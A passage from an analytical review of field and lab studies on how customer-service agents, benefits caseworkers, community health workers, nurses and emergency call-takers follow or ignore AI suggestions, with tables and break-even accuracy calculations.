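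A match also doesn't mean that the advice was correct. A suggestion can correctly identify a refund request but misstate the refund rules. An agent who accepts a wrong diagnosis may also record the wrong category at the end of the chat, so a case of over-reliance would be counted as a match. Because about 77% of cases were refunds, a program that wrote "refund" every time would have matched more often than the assistant did.

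The repeat contacts put a loose limit on how much harm the mismatched suggestions did. Mismatches made up three-tenths of the suggestions used. If using one made ten more customers in every hundred come back, using the AI in every chat would raise the repeat rate by about three percentage points, well outside the 1.8-point margin of error. Harm on that scale would have shown up unless the good suggestions had prevented about as many repeat contacts.

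Agents took between six and eight seconds on average to decide, which is long enough to read two short lines and compare them with what the customer has just written, but probably too short to open the order history or look up a rule. Such a quick check could catch a suggestion about the wrong problem but not one that misstated the solution. Ni and colleagues don't report whether agents took longer over mismatches, which would have been a sign that they had noticed something odd.

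The same data can't establish under-reliance either. Agents left more than three-quarters of matching suggestions unused, but they may have read some of those suggestions, agreed with them and typed the same thing in different words.

### Why the best-rated agents did worse

Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by the ratings customers had given them before the experiment.

| Agents by earlier rating | Used matching suggestions | Used mismatched suggestions | Decision time | Effect of access on rating |
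|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% | 7.7 s | +0.81 |
| Second | 26.7% | 22.6% | 7.4 s | +0.19 |
| Middle | 23.1% | 19.7% | 6.1 s | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 19.1% | 16.0% | 6.3 s | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% | 6.4 s | −0.28 |

The lowest-rated agents used the AI about twice as often as the highest-rated ones, whether or not its suggestion matched. Every group used mismatched suggestions three to four percentage points less often than matching ones, and Ni and colleagues conclude that the data don't show top agents to be better at detecting possible AI errors. Relative to each group's overall use, the top agents did better. They used mismatched suggestions 21% less often than matching ones, compared with 8% less often for the lowest group. Both groups still used most of the mismatched suggestions they would have used had the suggestions matched.

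The assistant seems to have helped the weakest agents most and harmed the best. Among the highest-rated fifth of agents, access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. No other group had a significant change in repeat contacts.

Ni and colleagues blame divided attention rather than over-reliance. They estimate that using the AI made top agents spend 27% more time away from a chat while they dealt with other customers, although the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.1). The agents' replies also became 9% slower. The delays came mainly in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant had done its work. About half of the switches took the agent to the opening stage of someone else's chat. Top agents with the assistant had no more chats open than top agents without it, so they seem to have divided their time differently. Most of the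 extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which fits customers giving up on a slow reply and starting again.

Ni and colleagues also argue that over-reliance can't explain the decline because top agents used the AI less than weaker agents did. This doesn't rule out over-reliance, because top agents write better replies and so could lose more each time they sent an AI suggestion instead. The timing of the delays is better evidence for divided attention. If divided attention caused the decline, the assistant harmed service without anyone following wrong advice, and a course about AI's errors would not prevent that harm.

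The differences between the groups may also be exaggerated. Agents whose ratings happened to be unusually high before the experiment would tend to fall back afterwards, and those with unusually low ratings would tend to improve, with or without AI. Comparing each group with agents in the same performance group who had no AI would remove this effect. But the model that Ni and colleagues describe adjusts for changes over time that all agents shared, and they list no separate adjustment for each performance group. The estimate for the lowest group is also hard to believe, because it implies that using the AI in every chat would raise those agents' ratings by 2.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.18 points for agents overall.

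### What agents said about busy periods

Five months after the experiment, Alibaba ran an anonymous survey about the assistant and received 834 valid responses. When asked when they tend to follow the assistant, 66.9% of agents chose peak hours or high workload, while only 8.8% chose a light workload. Just over half chose complex cases, compared with 28.2% for simple ones.

The logs from the experiment instead suggest that agents used the AI slightly less when they were busier. With each additional open chat, a given agent became 0.6 percentage points less likely to use a suggestion, so going from one open chat to four would reduce use by about two chats in a hundred. The difference between agents was larger. Those who had typically handled one more chat at a time before the experiment used the AI in about 11 fewer chats in a hundred than otherwise similar agents.

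The survey and the logs may conflict partly because "follow" can mean different things. The logs record use only when an agent sends a suggestion or copies it into the chat. An agent who glances at the diagnosis, believes it and types a reply has also followed the AI, but the logs don't record it. If hurried agents do this more often, both the survey and the logs could be accurate.

The number of open chats is also an imperfect measure of pressure. An agent with four chats may be waiting for three customers to find their receipts, while an agent with two angry customers and a long queue has no time to spare. The analysis did not adjust for the time of day, so agents might use the AI more during peak hours but less at the moments when they have the most chats open. At those moments they may not look at the assistant's box at all, because reading a suggestion takes attention and an agent who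 already knows the answer can save a few seconds by ignoring it.

Alibaba may also have surveyed somewhat different people. About 19% of respondents had worked for more than two years, but every agent in the experiment had less than one year in the job when it began, so some respondents either hadn't taken part or were counting earlier jobs. By the time of the survey, Alibaba had given the assistant to all its agents, and they'd had months to get used to it. Respondents may also more easily remember a time when the assistant helped them out of trouble than the many times they ignored it.

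The logs are better evidence of what agents actually sent than the survey is, and they show that workload made very little difference. The survey answer therefore adds little to the laboratory finding that people rely on AI more under time pressure. But neither source shows whether agents become worse at rejecting bad suggestions when they are busy. Testing this would require comparing how often agents used mismatched suggestions when they had one chat open and when they had four. Ni and colleagues report the effects of workload and mismatches only separately.

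### When the AI answers the customer itself

In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI system that replied to some customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who supervised this system with 345 who handled all their chats themselves. The system took only standard cases, which made up less than 10% of chats. The supervising workers handled their other customers themselves and could take over the AI's chats at any time. An algorithm called them in if the AI couldn't solve the problem or the customer seemed frustrated.

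An agent using the assistant could stop a bad reply before the customer saw it, but under the new system the worker had to notice the trouble after the reply had arrived, while chatting with somebody else. Failing to notice it would be an omission error.

The AI made chats shorter and had little effect on whether customers came back within seven days, but it substantially lowered ratings for the chats it handled. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the AI could not solve a problem. They were much less successful when the algorithm called them in because the customer was already frustrated. They also tried less hard in those cases, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did better, perhaps because they arrived earlier or chose chats that were easier to rescue.

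Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, attributes workers' lower effort with frustrated customers to their knowing that a bad experience is hard to reverse, in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. Pay may have weakened their effort more generally. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, and for ordinary chats it multiplied the total by a bonus for quality. For chats assigned to the AI, it paid by volume whether the AI or the worker had handled them, so a worker who stepped in did extra work for the same fee. The same was true when workers stepped in after technical failures, so pay can't explain why they made less effort with frustrated customers in particular.

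Supervising the AI may have helped workers with the chats they handled themselves. They switched away from those chats less often, and customers rated the chats more highly. In the earlier experiment, the assistant seemed to have the opposite effect on top agents. This may be because AI frees workers' attention when it handles whole chats, but not when it speeds up the first minute of every chat.

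### Evidence from other call centres

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the gradual introduction of an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, at a large American software company. Among 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, the assistant increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%, mostly because agents worked faster. As at Alibaba, faster service did not come with a clear improvement in how often agents solved the problem. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

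The most skilled agents again did slightly worse, with small declines in resolution and satisfaction, yet they increased their use of the AI as quickly as everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may have been over-relying on it, because sending an adequate suggestion takes less effort than writing an excellent reply. They didn't measure whether the suggestions were wrong, so this is a conjecture.

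Agents followed 38% of the suggestions in that study. The figure isn't directly comparable with Alibaba's 21.5%, because it counts individual suggestions instead of chats and includes cases where an agent typed something very similar to the AI's text. The software was also designed to make no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic, which presumably prevented some of its worst advice from reaching agents. Agents received three hours of online training before they got access to the tool and no training on it afterwards.

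That study also offers some evidence against simple dependence on AI. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among those who had followed its advice closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problems. Still, the agents seem to have learned something from the suggestions they sent. A rule discouraging them from using the AI might have prevented some over-reliance, but also that learning.

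Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, mainly measured how AI suggestions affected agents' reply speed and customers' mood. They used a rollout in which a company gave its agents access to the suggestions at different, effectively random times between December 2020 and November 2021. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the 138 agents replied 22% faster with AI suggestions. Customers' mood improved overall but barely changed when they were complaining again about the same problem. Many of those repeat complaints were about failures that a reply could not fix, such as recurring delivery problems.

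When a chatbot had failed to help a customer, a very quick reply from an agent made the customer suspect they were still talking to a bot, while a slower reply improved their mood. Taking a few extra seconds to check the AI's suggestion in such a chat might therefore have done no harm. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Zhang and Narayandas measured service performance, not how often agents sent wrong advice.

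Agents at a power company's call centre in China gave the most concrete descriptions of AI errors. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 of them about a tool that transcribed calls and filled in forms. It broke up phone numbers, confused words that sound alike and handled strong accents poorly. Its summaries were often wordy, and one team leader said that typing a short one from scratch could be faster than trimming the AI's.

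The forms were riskier than the summaries. The tool suggested a customer's address and used it to choose the power supply unit responsible. If the agent missed a wrong address, the problem could go to the wrong unit while the customer waited. The team leader warned that accepting the defaults without checking would produce many errors.

Agents mostly ignored another feature, which labelled the customer's emotions. They said it judged mood by volume and treated people speaking normally as if they had an attitude problem. If they were right, ignoring the labels was sensible and not under-reliance. But Qin and colleagues had no logs of how often the labels were wrong or how often agents accepted a bad default. The interviews show that agents encountered wrong output and had to correct it, but not how much they missed.

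Without a new experiment, a call centre could measure how often its agents send customers wrong AI suggestions. It could ask experienced staff to grade a few hundred suggestions against the customer's messages and the company's rules, without telling them what the agent had sent. It could then look up how many of the wrong suggestions reached a customer. Comparing busy and quiet periods in the same sample would show whether pressure made agents worse at catching errors.

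## Benefits caseworkers and community health workers with chatbots

Alibaba's logs record which suggestions agents sent, but not which were wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs in social services* by deciding in advance which suggestions would be wrong. They ran a randomized experiment with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for public benefits. The questions were about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-assistance programme formerly called food stamps.

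These caseworkers advise clients on whether to apply for benefits and help them with the application, so a wrong answer can discourage an eligible family from applying, even though the caseworkers don't decide who gets benefits. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average. Advising on many programmes makes it hard to become expert in any one, and only seven of the 125 said they were very familiar with the material in the test.

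Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Among adults, only those who are older or have a disability can. Gosciak and colleagues based the questions on mistakes that government benefits offices often make, and two experts confirmed each answer.

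Thirty-one caseworkers worked without a chatbot, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The text appeared gradually, like a live chatbot's, but language models had written it beforehand. Experts and researchers had picked the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for 35 of the 89 questions used, also the most plausible wrong one. Each caseworker in the chatbot group saw 0 to 21 wrong suggestions, so the simulated chatbots were 53% to 100% accurate.

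| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Average caseworker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Weak (53–73% accurate) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| Strong (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Caseworkers who worked alone got half the questions right, well above the 20–25% expected from guessing. Even the weak chatbots raised their scores on average. But caseworkers always scored lower than they would have by copying the chatbot's answers, by 6 points with the weak chatbots and 22 with the strong ones.

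### Where wrong suggestions did the most harm

Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of a single suggestion using the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. They classed questions as easy, medium or hard by how well caseworkers without a chatbot did on them. The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, is the chatbot accuracy at which the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones cancel out.

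| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

Wrong suggestions cut accuracy most on easy questions, by 45 percentage points. That was a drop of about 60%, roughly the same proportion as on medium questions, but it was larger in percentage points because caseworkers got more of the easy questions right to begin with. The result is still surprising, because most caseworkers evidently knew the answers to the easy questions, and people who know an answer should be better able to stick to it.

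The break-even figure comes from weighing the two kinds of suggestion by how often each occurs. If a chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases, caseworkers' accuracy is

*p* × (accuracy with a right suggestion) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy with a wrong suggestion)

The chatbot makes no difference when this equals their accuracy without any suggestion. For all 35 questions, that means

72.9*p* + 18.5(1 − *p*) = 38

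and *p* is about 0.36. For the easy questions it means

85.4*p* + 29.7(1 − *p*) = 75

and *p* is about 0.81.

A chatbot that was right 70% of the time on every kind of question would raise accuracy across all 35 questions from 38% to about 57%, but lower it on the easy ones from 75% to about 69%.

Caseworkers should therefore be more willing to use a chatbot on questions they find hard than on questions they could answer themselves. Gosciak and colleagues instead suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility, and should check the information they give. That makes sense if the caseworker has time to look up the rule. A caseworker with neither the time nor a chatbot will probably answer a hard eligibility question incorrectly.

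The 81% figure is rough and probably too high. It rests on four questions, each answered by an average of about 16 caseworkers without a chatbot. Some questions must have counted as easy partly because those few people happened to do well on them. If true accuracy without help were 70% instead of 75%, the break-even point would fall to 72%. The wrong suggestions were also the most plausible ones available, so they may have misled people more than ordinary chatbot errors would.

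The threshold also applies to the chatbot's accuracy on easy questions, which is probably higher than its overall accuracy. About a third of the test questions were easy, but only 4 of the 35 questions with a wrong suggestion were easy. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time overall could still be right well over 81% of the time on questions caseworkers find easy.

### Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones

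After the test, caseworkers estimated what percentage of the chatbot's suggestions had been correct. Their average estimate was 76%, and the actual average was 86%. The estimates were almost unrelated to the actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

The correlation was low partly because more than half of the 94 caseworkers had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate, which left little variation to detect. But 26 of the 94 saw a wrong suggestion on more than a quarter of the questions, and someone with a good sense of the rules should have noticed that.

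Gosciak and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often caseworkers followed good and bad chatbots, or in how often they followed suggestions at the beginning and end of the test. A caseworker's earlier choices better predicted whether they would follow a suggestion. Someone who had followed 80% of the earlier suggestions was about seven percentage points more likely to follow the next one than someone who had followed 70%. Years of experience made little difference to accuracy, unlike in the mammogram experiment, where very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice.

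Caseworkers had little chance to learn how accurate their chatbot was. The paper describes no feedback during the test, so they could recognize an error only if they already knew the rule. In everyday work, too, a caseworker who gives a client a wrong answer may never hear about it. Feedback in training could help caseworkers judge the chatbot's accuracy, but this experiment didn't test that.

Caseworkers who thought more highly of the chatbot scored higher, even after the researchers adjusted for its actual accuracy. Almost every chatbot was more accurate than the caseworkers were on their own, so those who followed it more often tended to do better, even if they were no better at judging its answers. A course that only made everyone more suspicious of AI would probably have lowered scores in this test.

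### Correct advice that caseworkers ignored

Caseworkers with strong chatbots scored 76%, though they could have scored 98% by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". In their account, caseworkers' accuracy begins to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot is about 80% accurate, and the gap becomes pronounced above 90%. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions still got 35% wrong.

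The gap is well established, but it is less certain that caseworkers' accuracy levels off, as the word "plateau" implies. The researchers also fitted a straight line, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.57 points to caseworkers' accuracy. That line comes within three points of caseworkers' average accuracy with the weak, medium and strong chatbots.

Caseworkers' accuracy would also rise in a straight line with the chatbot's if they followed advice at the same rate whatever its quality. Each wrong suggestion that was corrected would help them equally, but they would never reach 100% because they would still reject some correct suggestions. On this reading, improving a chatbot from 90% to 100% accuracy is still worthwhile, but caseworkers' accuracy would rise by only a little over half as much.

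Ignoring right advice was a larger problem in this test than following wrong advice. The chatbot that inspired the experiment came from Nava PBC, which builds software for government programmes, and answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On 100 questions like the 35 in the table, such a chatbot would give 85 right suggestions, but caseworkers would still answer about 23 of those 85 questions wrongly. Its 15 wrong suggestions would lead them to miss about three questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. On easy questions the two figures would be closer, at about 12 and 7.

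Alibaba's agents may have typed unused suggestions in their own words, but rewording can't explain the caseworkers' wrong answers. Gosciak and colleagues believe the cause is a lack of trust. Inattention seems a less likely cause. Although 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, among caseworkers with strong chatbots, those who passed did no better than the group as a whole.

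Some caseworkers may also have been confident in a wrong answer. The questions were based on common mistakes, so the correct suggestion often contradicted a common belief in the field. The suggestions included no quotes from policy documents, so a caseworker who disagreed with one had only the chatbot's explanation to judge it by. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether citations improve accuracy.

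### Deference without a deadline

Gosciak and colleagues set no deadline. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, a negligible difference. Time pressure therefore can't explain why they followed the chatbot's wrong suggestions.

The similar times suggest that caseworkers who saw a suggestion may have spent less time thinking about the question themselves, since reading a suggestion takes a few seconds. They used the button that skipped the chatbot's typing effect on only 13% of questions.

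Relaxing a speed target may therefore not be enough to prevent over-reliance. These caseworkers had unlimited time and still gave about half as many right answers when the suggestion was wrong. But they couldn't look up the rule, which is the most useful thing a caseworker can do with extra time. The results therefore apply better to situations where caseworkers can check a suggestion only against memory, as is often the case with a client on the phone.

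### What caseworkers did with a real chatbot

Caseworkers in the experiment saw a suggestion whether or not they wanted one, while those in a pilot of Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles County had to open the tool and type a question. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on 61 caseworkers at six organizations over 14 weeks. About 65% used the chatbot, and they asked it an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. In the survey, 40% of respondents counted as likely to recommend the chatbot to colleagues, and about 29% were unenthusiastic, judging by the overall score.

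Use was also higher at sites that handle new clients rapidly than at those that manage cases over a long period. The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training and had support from their organization and colleagues. The training may have encouraged people to use the tool, but heavier use isn't evidence that it made them better at judging the tool's answers.

According to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), caseworkers liked getting an answer in seconds while a client sat in the office. They also used the chatbot to double-check steps and required documents before recommending anything. Others forgot it existed because they checked benefits only once or twice a month. Some worried that its rules were out of date, and some felt they already knew the answer.

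Nava lists that last reason among the barriers to use. But the break-even calculation suggests that skipping the chatbot on familiar questions is often sensible, if caseworkers are right about what they know. A tool that people consult only when unsure should do less harm on easy questions than one that comments on everything. However, it can't help caseworkers who are confident but wrong, because they won't consult it.

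Nava's chatbot also made checking easier than the simulated ones did. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* explains that each answer comes with quotations from the official manuals and links to the originals. Ordinary software copies the quotations from the documents, so the language model can't invent them. The developers also instructed the chatbot to say it didn't know the answer when the manuals didn't contain one. Reading a quoted rule is much faster than finding it in a manual of several hundred pages, but the quotation only helps caseworkers who read it.

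The chatbot's speed may make that less likely. Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* describes it as a tool for caseworkers to use during phone calls with clients. One caseworker was pleased to have answers within seconds, instead of writing down a client's questions, searching for the answers and reading them back later. Clients benefit from the shorter wait, but caseworkers used to read the rules during that delay, and with the chatbot they can act without having read any of them.

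These usage figures don't measure how often caseworkers passed on a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% on average, but this estimate isn't based on the answers clients received in the pilot. It is close to the relative gain in the randomized experiment, where average accuracy rose from 49% to 70% with a chatbot.

### A friendly voice and an official one

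In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) varied whom a chatbot seemed to speak for, whereas the simulated chatbots in Los Angeles differed only in accuracy. They studied 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in Rajasthan. ASHAs are women who provide basic health services in their own communities in rural India, especially to mothers and newborns. The participants had done the job for almost 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

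Each ASHA read four mock WhatsApp exchanges between an ASHA and a chatbot and said whether she would follow the chatbot's advice. About half of the 244 judgements were on wrong advice. Half of the exchanges were about questions with a clear answer, such as when to give a vaccine. The rest were about situations where official guidance conflicts with local reality, such as when a family objects to a hospital birth.

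The chatbot gave its advice under one of four identities. It spoke as a plain robot, cited the percentage of local ASHAs who followed the same advice, described a fellow ASHA who had followed it, or cited health department guidelines. The table shows the share of ASHAs who said they would follow the advice.

| Chatbot's identity | Right advice, clear question | Wrong advice, clear question | Right advice, ambiguous question | Wrong advice, ambiguous question |
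|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Local ASHAs in general | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| A fellow ASHA | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

ASHAs rejected almost all the wrong advice from the health department version and accepted most of the right advice, even though an official voice might be expected to make people more obedient. One told Wadhwa and colleagues that the official style made her slow down and compare the message with what she already knew, which was how she noticed the mistake. Another said that when the fellow-ASHA version confirmed something in a friendly way, she didn't stop to think.

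The ASHAs nevertheless liked the friendly version best. In pairwise comparisons, they chose it in 53 of its 61 comparisons and chose the health department version 11 times. An employer who selected a chatbot based on workers' preferences would have picked the one whose errors they were most likely to accept.

The percentages come from very few answers. On clear questions, 1 of 11 ASHAs accepted wrong advice from the health department, while 18 of 20 accepted it from a fellow ASHA. On ambiguous questions, 1 of 14 accepted it from the department and 16 of 16 from a fellow ASHA. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but their true size is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 41% for 1 of 11, and from about 68% to 99% for 18 of 20.

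A more serious problem is that the official and friendly versions of the wrong messages made different claims. In the hospital-birth case, the official version said health department guidelines told ASHAs not to insist if the family refused. An ASHA with government training could recognize this as false. The friendly version said a colleague had stopped counselling a family that resisted, which could well be true and might sometimes be wise. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that trusting peers usually serves ASHAs well. Some of what they count as over-reliance on a chatbot may therefore be reasonable trust in a colleague.

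The study also had only five questions of each kind, and the researchers didn't balance them perfectly across the four identities. If the health department version got the more obvious errors, that would explain part of the difference. The ASHAs gave an opinion about a picture during an interview, with no patient involved and apparently no deadline. The study is good evidence that presentation can affect whether experienced workers accept wrong advice. It is too small to show that an official voice would protect them, especially after months of use, when they might no longer notice it.

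Knowing the job may not be enough to judge a chatbot's answer, as one ASHA's account shows. She read in a chatbot's message that a vaccine missed at nine months should not be given later. She had never heard this and was confused, but she agreed because, according to the message, a colleague had given the same advice. She thought it might be an update she hadn't been trained on. Benefits caseworkers can face the same uncertainty because their rules change. Gosciak and colleagues mention a recent law that ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrant groups. When a chatbot's answer contradicts a worker's training, the worker can't tell from the answer alone whether it is an error or a recent change, and has to check the source.

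Wadhwa and colleagues consider under-reliance less dangerous than over-reliance, because an ASHA who rejects correct advice falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers. That argument depends on how good those alternatives are. The Los Angeles caseworkers were wrong about half the time when they relied on memory alone, so ignoring the chatbot would often have left a client worse off.

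## Nurses and emergency call-takers with AI warnings

Hospitals and emergency call centres also use AI to warn staff about dangers they may not have noticed, whereas a caseworker who consults a chatbot already knows there is a question to answer. A false alarm can cause a commission error, and a falsely low risk score can cause an omission error.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Most of the students were undergraduates, and the screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). The experiment compared four conditions: no AI, a predicted percentage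 chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, and both together.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Performance could fall by more than 100% because good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. In a simplified illustration, the score is the average concern rating for emergency patients minus the average for the others. A nurse without AI might give emergency patients 7 and the others 3, for a score of 4. Good predictions might raise the score to 6.4, which is 60% better. If misleading predictions lead the nurse to give everyone a 5, the score is zero, which is 100% worse. If they lead the nurse to give emergency patients 4.6 and the others 5.4, the score is −0.8, which is 120%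 worse, because the nurse is now more worried about the patients who are not emergencies. This fits Morey and colleagues' report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone, so in principle each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. Instead, the AI's misleading predictions led participants to misjudge cases they would otherwise have judged well. Among benefits caseworkers, wrong suggestions likewise did the most harm on easy questions.

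A tool like this could still improve average performance. Suppose every prediction were either very good or very misleading, and unaided performance were the same in both cases. The tool would then break even if about 64% of its predictions were good. But Morey and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong test for safety-critical work, because many small benefits can outweigh a rare disaster in the average. Missing one emergency can be fatal, while a little more concern about a patient who already looks very ill may change nothing.

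### Why the annotations did little

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. This is possibly because the percentage nearly answered the question participants were given, while the annotations only pointed to evidence they still had to interpret.

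Participants did not reliably recognize which predictions were wrong. Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that participants were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to it. If so, telling nurses to try harder would do little good.

Ohio State University's account of the study also warns that brief training in the technology is not enough to ensure safety. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because its four conditions varied what the screen showed, not how much training participants had. Better evidence comes from doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course and still made more errors when ChatGPT was wrong.

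The participants also had only the information on a screen. A nurse at the bedside can examine the patient and may find something the AI has not taken into account.

### Pressure from a colleague and a protocol

Scientific American's 2026 article *AI enters the exam room* describes a case involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. He was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

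Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that her body might not clear the extra fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

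The alert may have been correct, since the article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis. The protocol's standard treatment for sepsis, giving fluids, was dangerous for this patient. Giving them would therefore not necessarily have been over-reliance, but it would have been a mistake to choose her treatment based on the warning alone.

A course on AI's error rates might not have helped, because the charge nurse could reasonably have replied that the alert was probably right. Hart needed to know what fluids do to a patient with failing kidneys, and he needed the confidence to refuse an instruction. Nurses could practice refusing in training scenarios where a colleague insists on following the alert. The colleague should be right in some scenarios, because wrongly refusing can delay treatment for sepsis.

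This is one nurse's recollection, and the hospital declined to comment. The doctor's decision suggests Hart's objection was sound, but people are more likely to tell a journalist about a justified refusal than about one that harmed a patient.

Other nurses in the article complain about alerts that waste their time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, including those they might otherwise ignore, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Whether the policy is wasteful depends on how many emergencies the other half of the alerts reveal that nurses would have missed.

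### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In a trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, AI alerts had little effect on the call-takers who received them. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a system that monitored emergency calls and estimated every second whether the patient's heart had stopped. The call-takers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of job training. Recognizing a cardiac arrest quickly matters because the call-taker can then tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR).

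When the system flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the call-taker saw an alert. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the flag was correct.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognized by the call-taker | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Call-taker began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

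The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Call-takers recognized the arrest an average of 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. They missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen.

*To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of the trial's researchers, reports that call-takers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, although they knew how well the system had performed in earlier tests. The paper suggests that call-takers did not trust the system, perhaps because it gave many false alarms and no explanation or level of confidence.

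About 82% of the alerts in the trial were false, but an alert was still useful information. Fewer than 1% of all calls concerned a cardiac arrest, compared with about 18% of those that triggered an alert, so an arrest was about 27 times as likely on a call with an alert as on an average call. Call-takers had good reason not to believe every alert, but an 18% chance of an arrest easily justified asking the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, which Amann and colleagues say the protocol required.

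Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have led call-takers to recognize 54 more arrests across both groups, but also to send a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that did not need one. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognized. There would have been fewer extra responses than false alerts, because call-takers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts. The total number of ambulances sent out would have risen by only 2.7%.

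The alerts may still have helped. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but call-takers already recognized 90.5% of these arrests without an alert, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, and a 7-point improvement would have prevented most of the misses.

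The trial also could not show whether call-takers would come to rely on the system too much. The system missed 15% of all arrests, and the main analysis excluded those calls. A call-taker who trusted the system might take the absence of an alert as reassurance and make an omission error. That was less likely during the trial because call-takers knew that an alert might be hidden from them.

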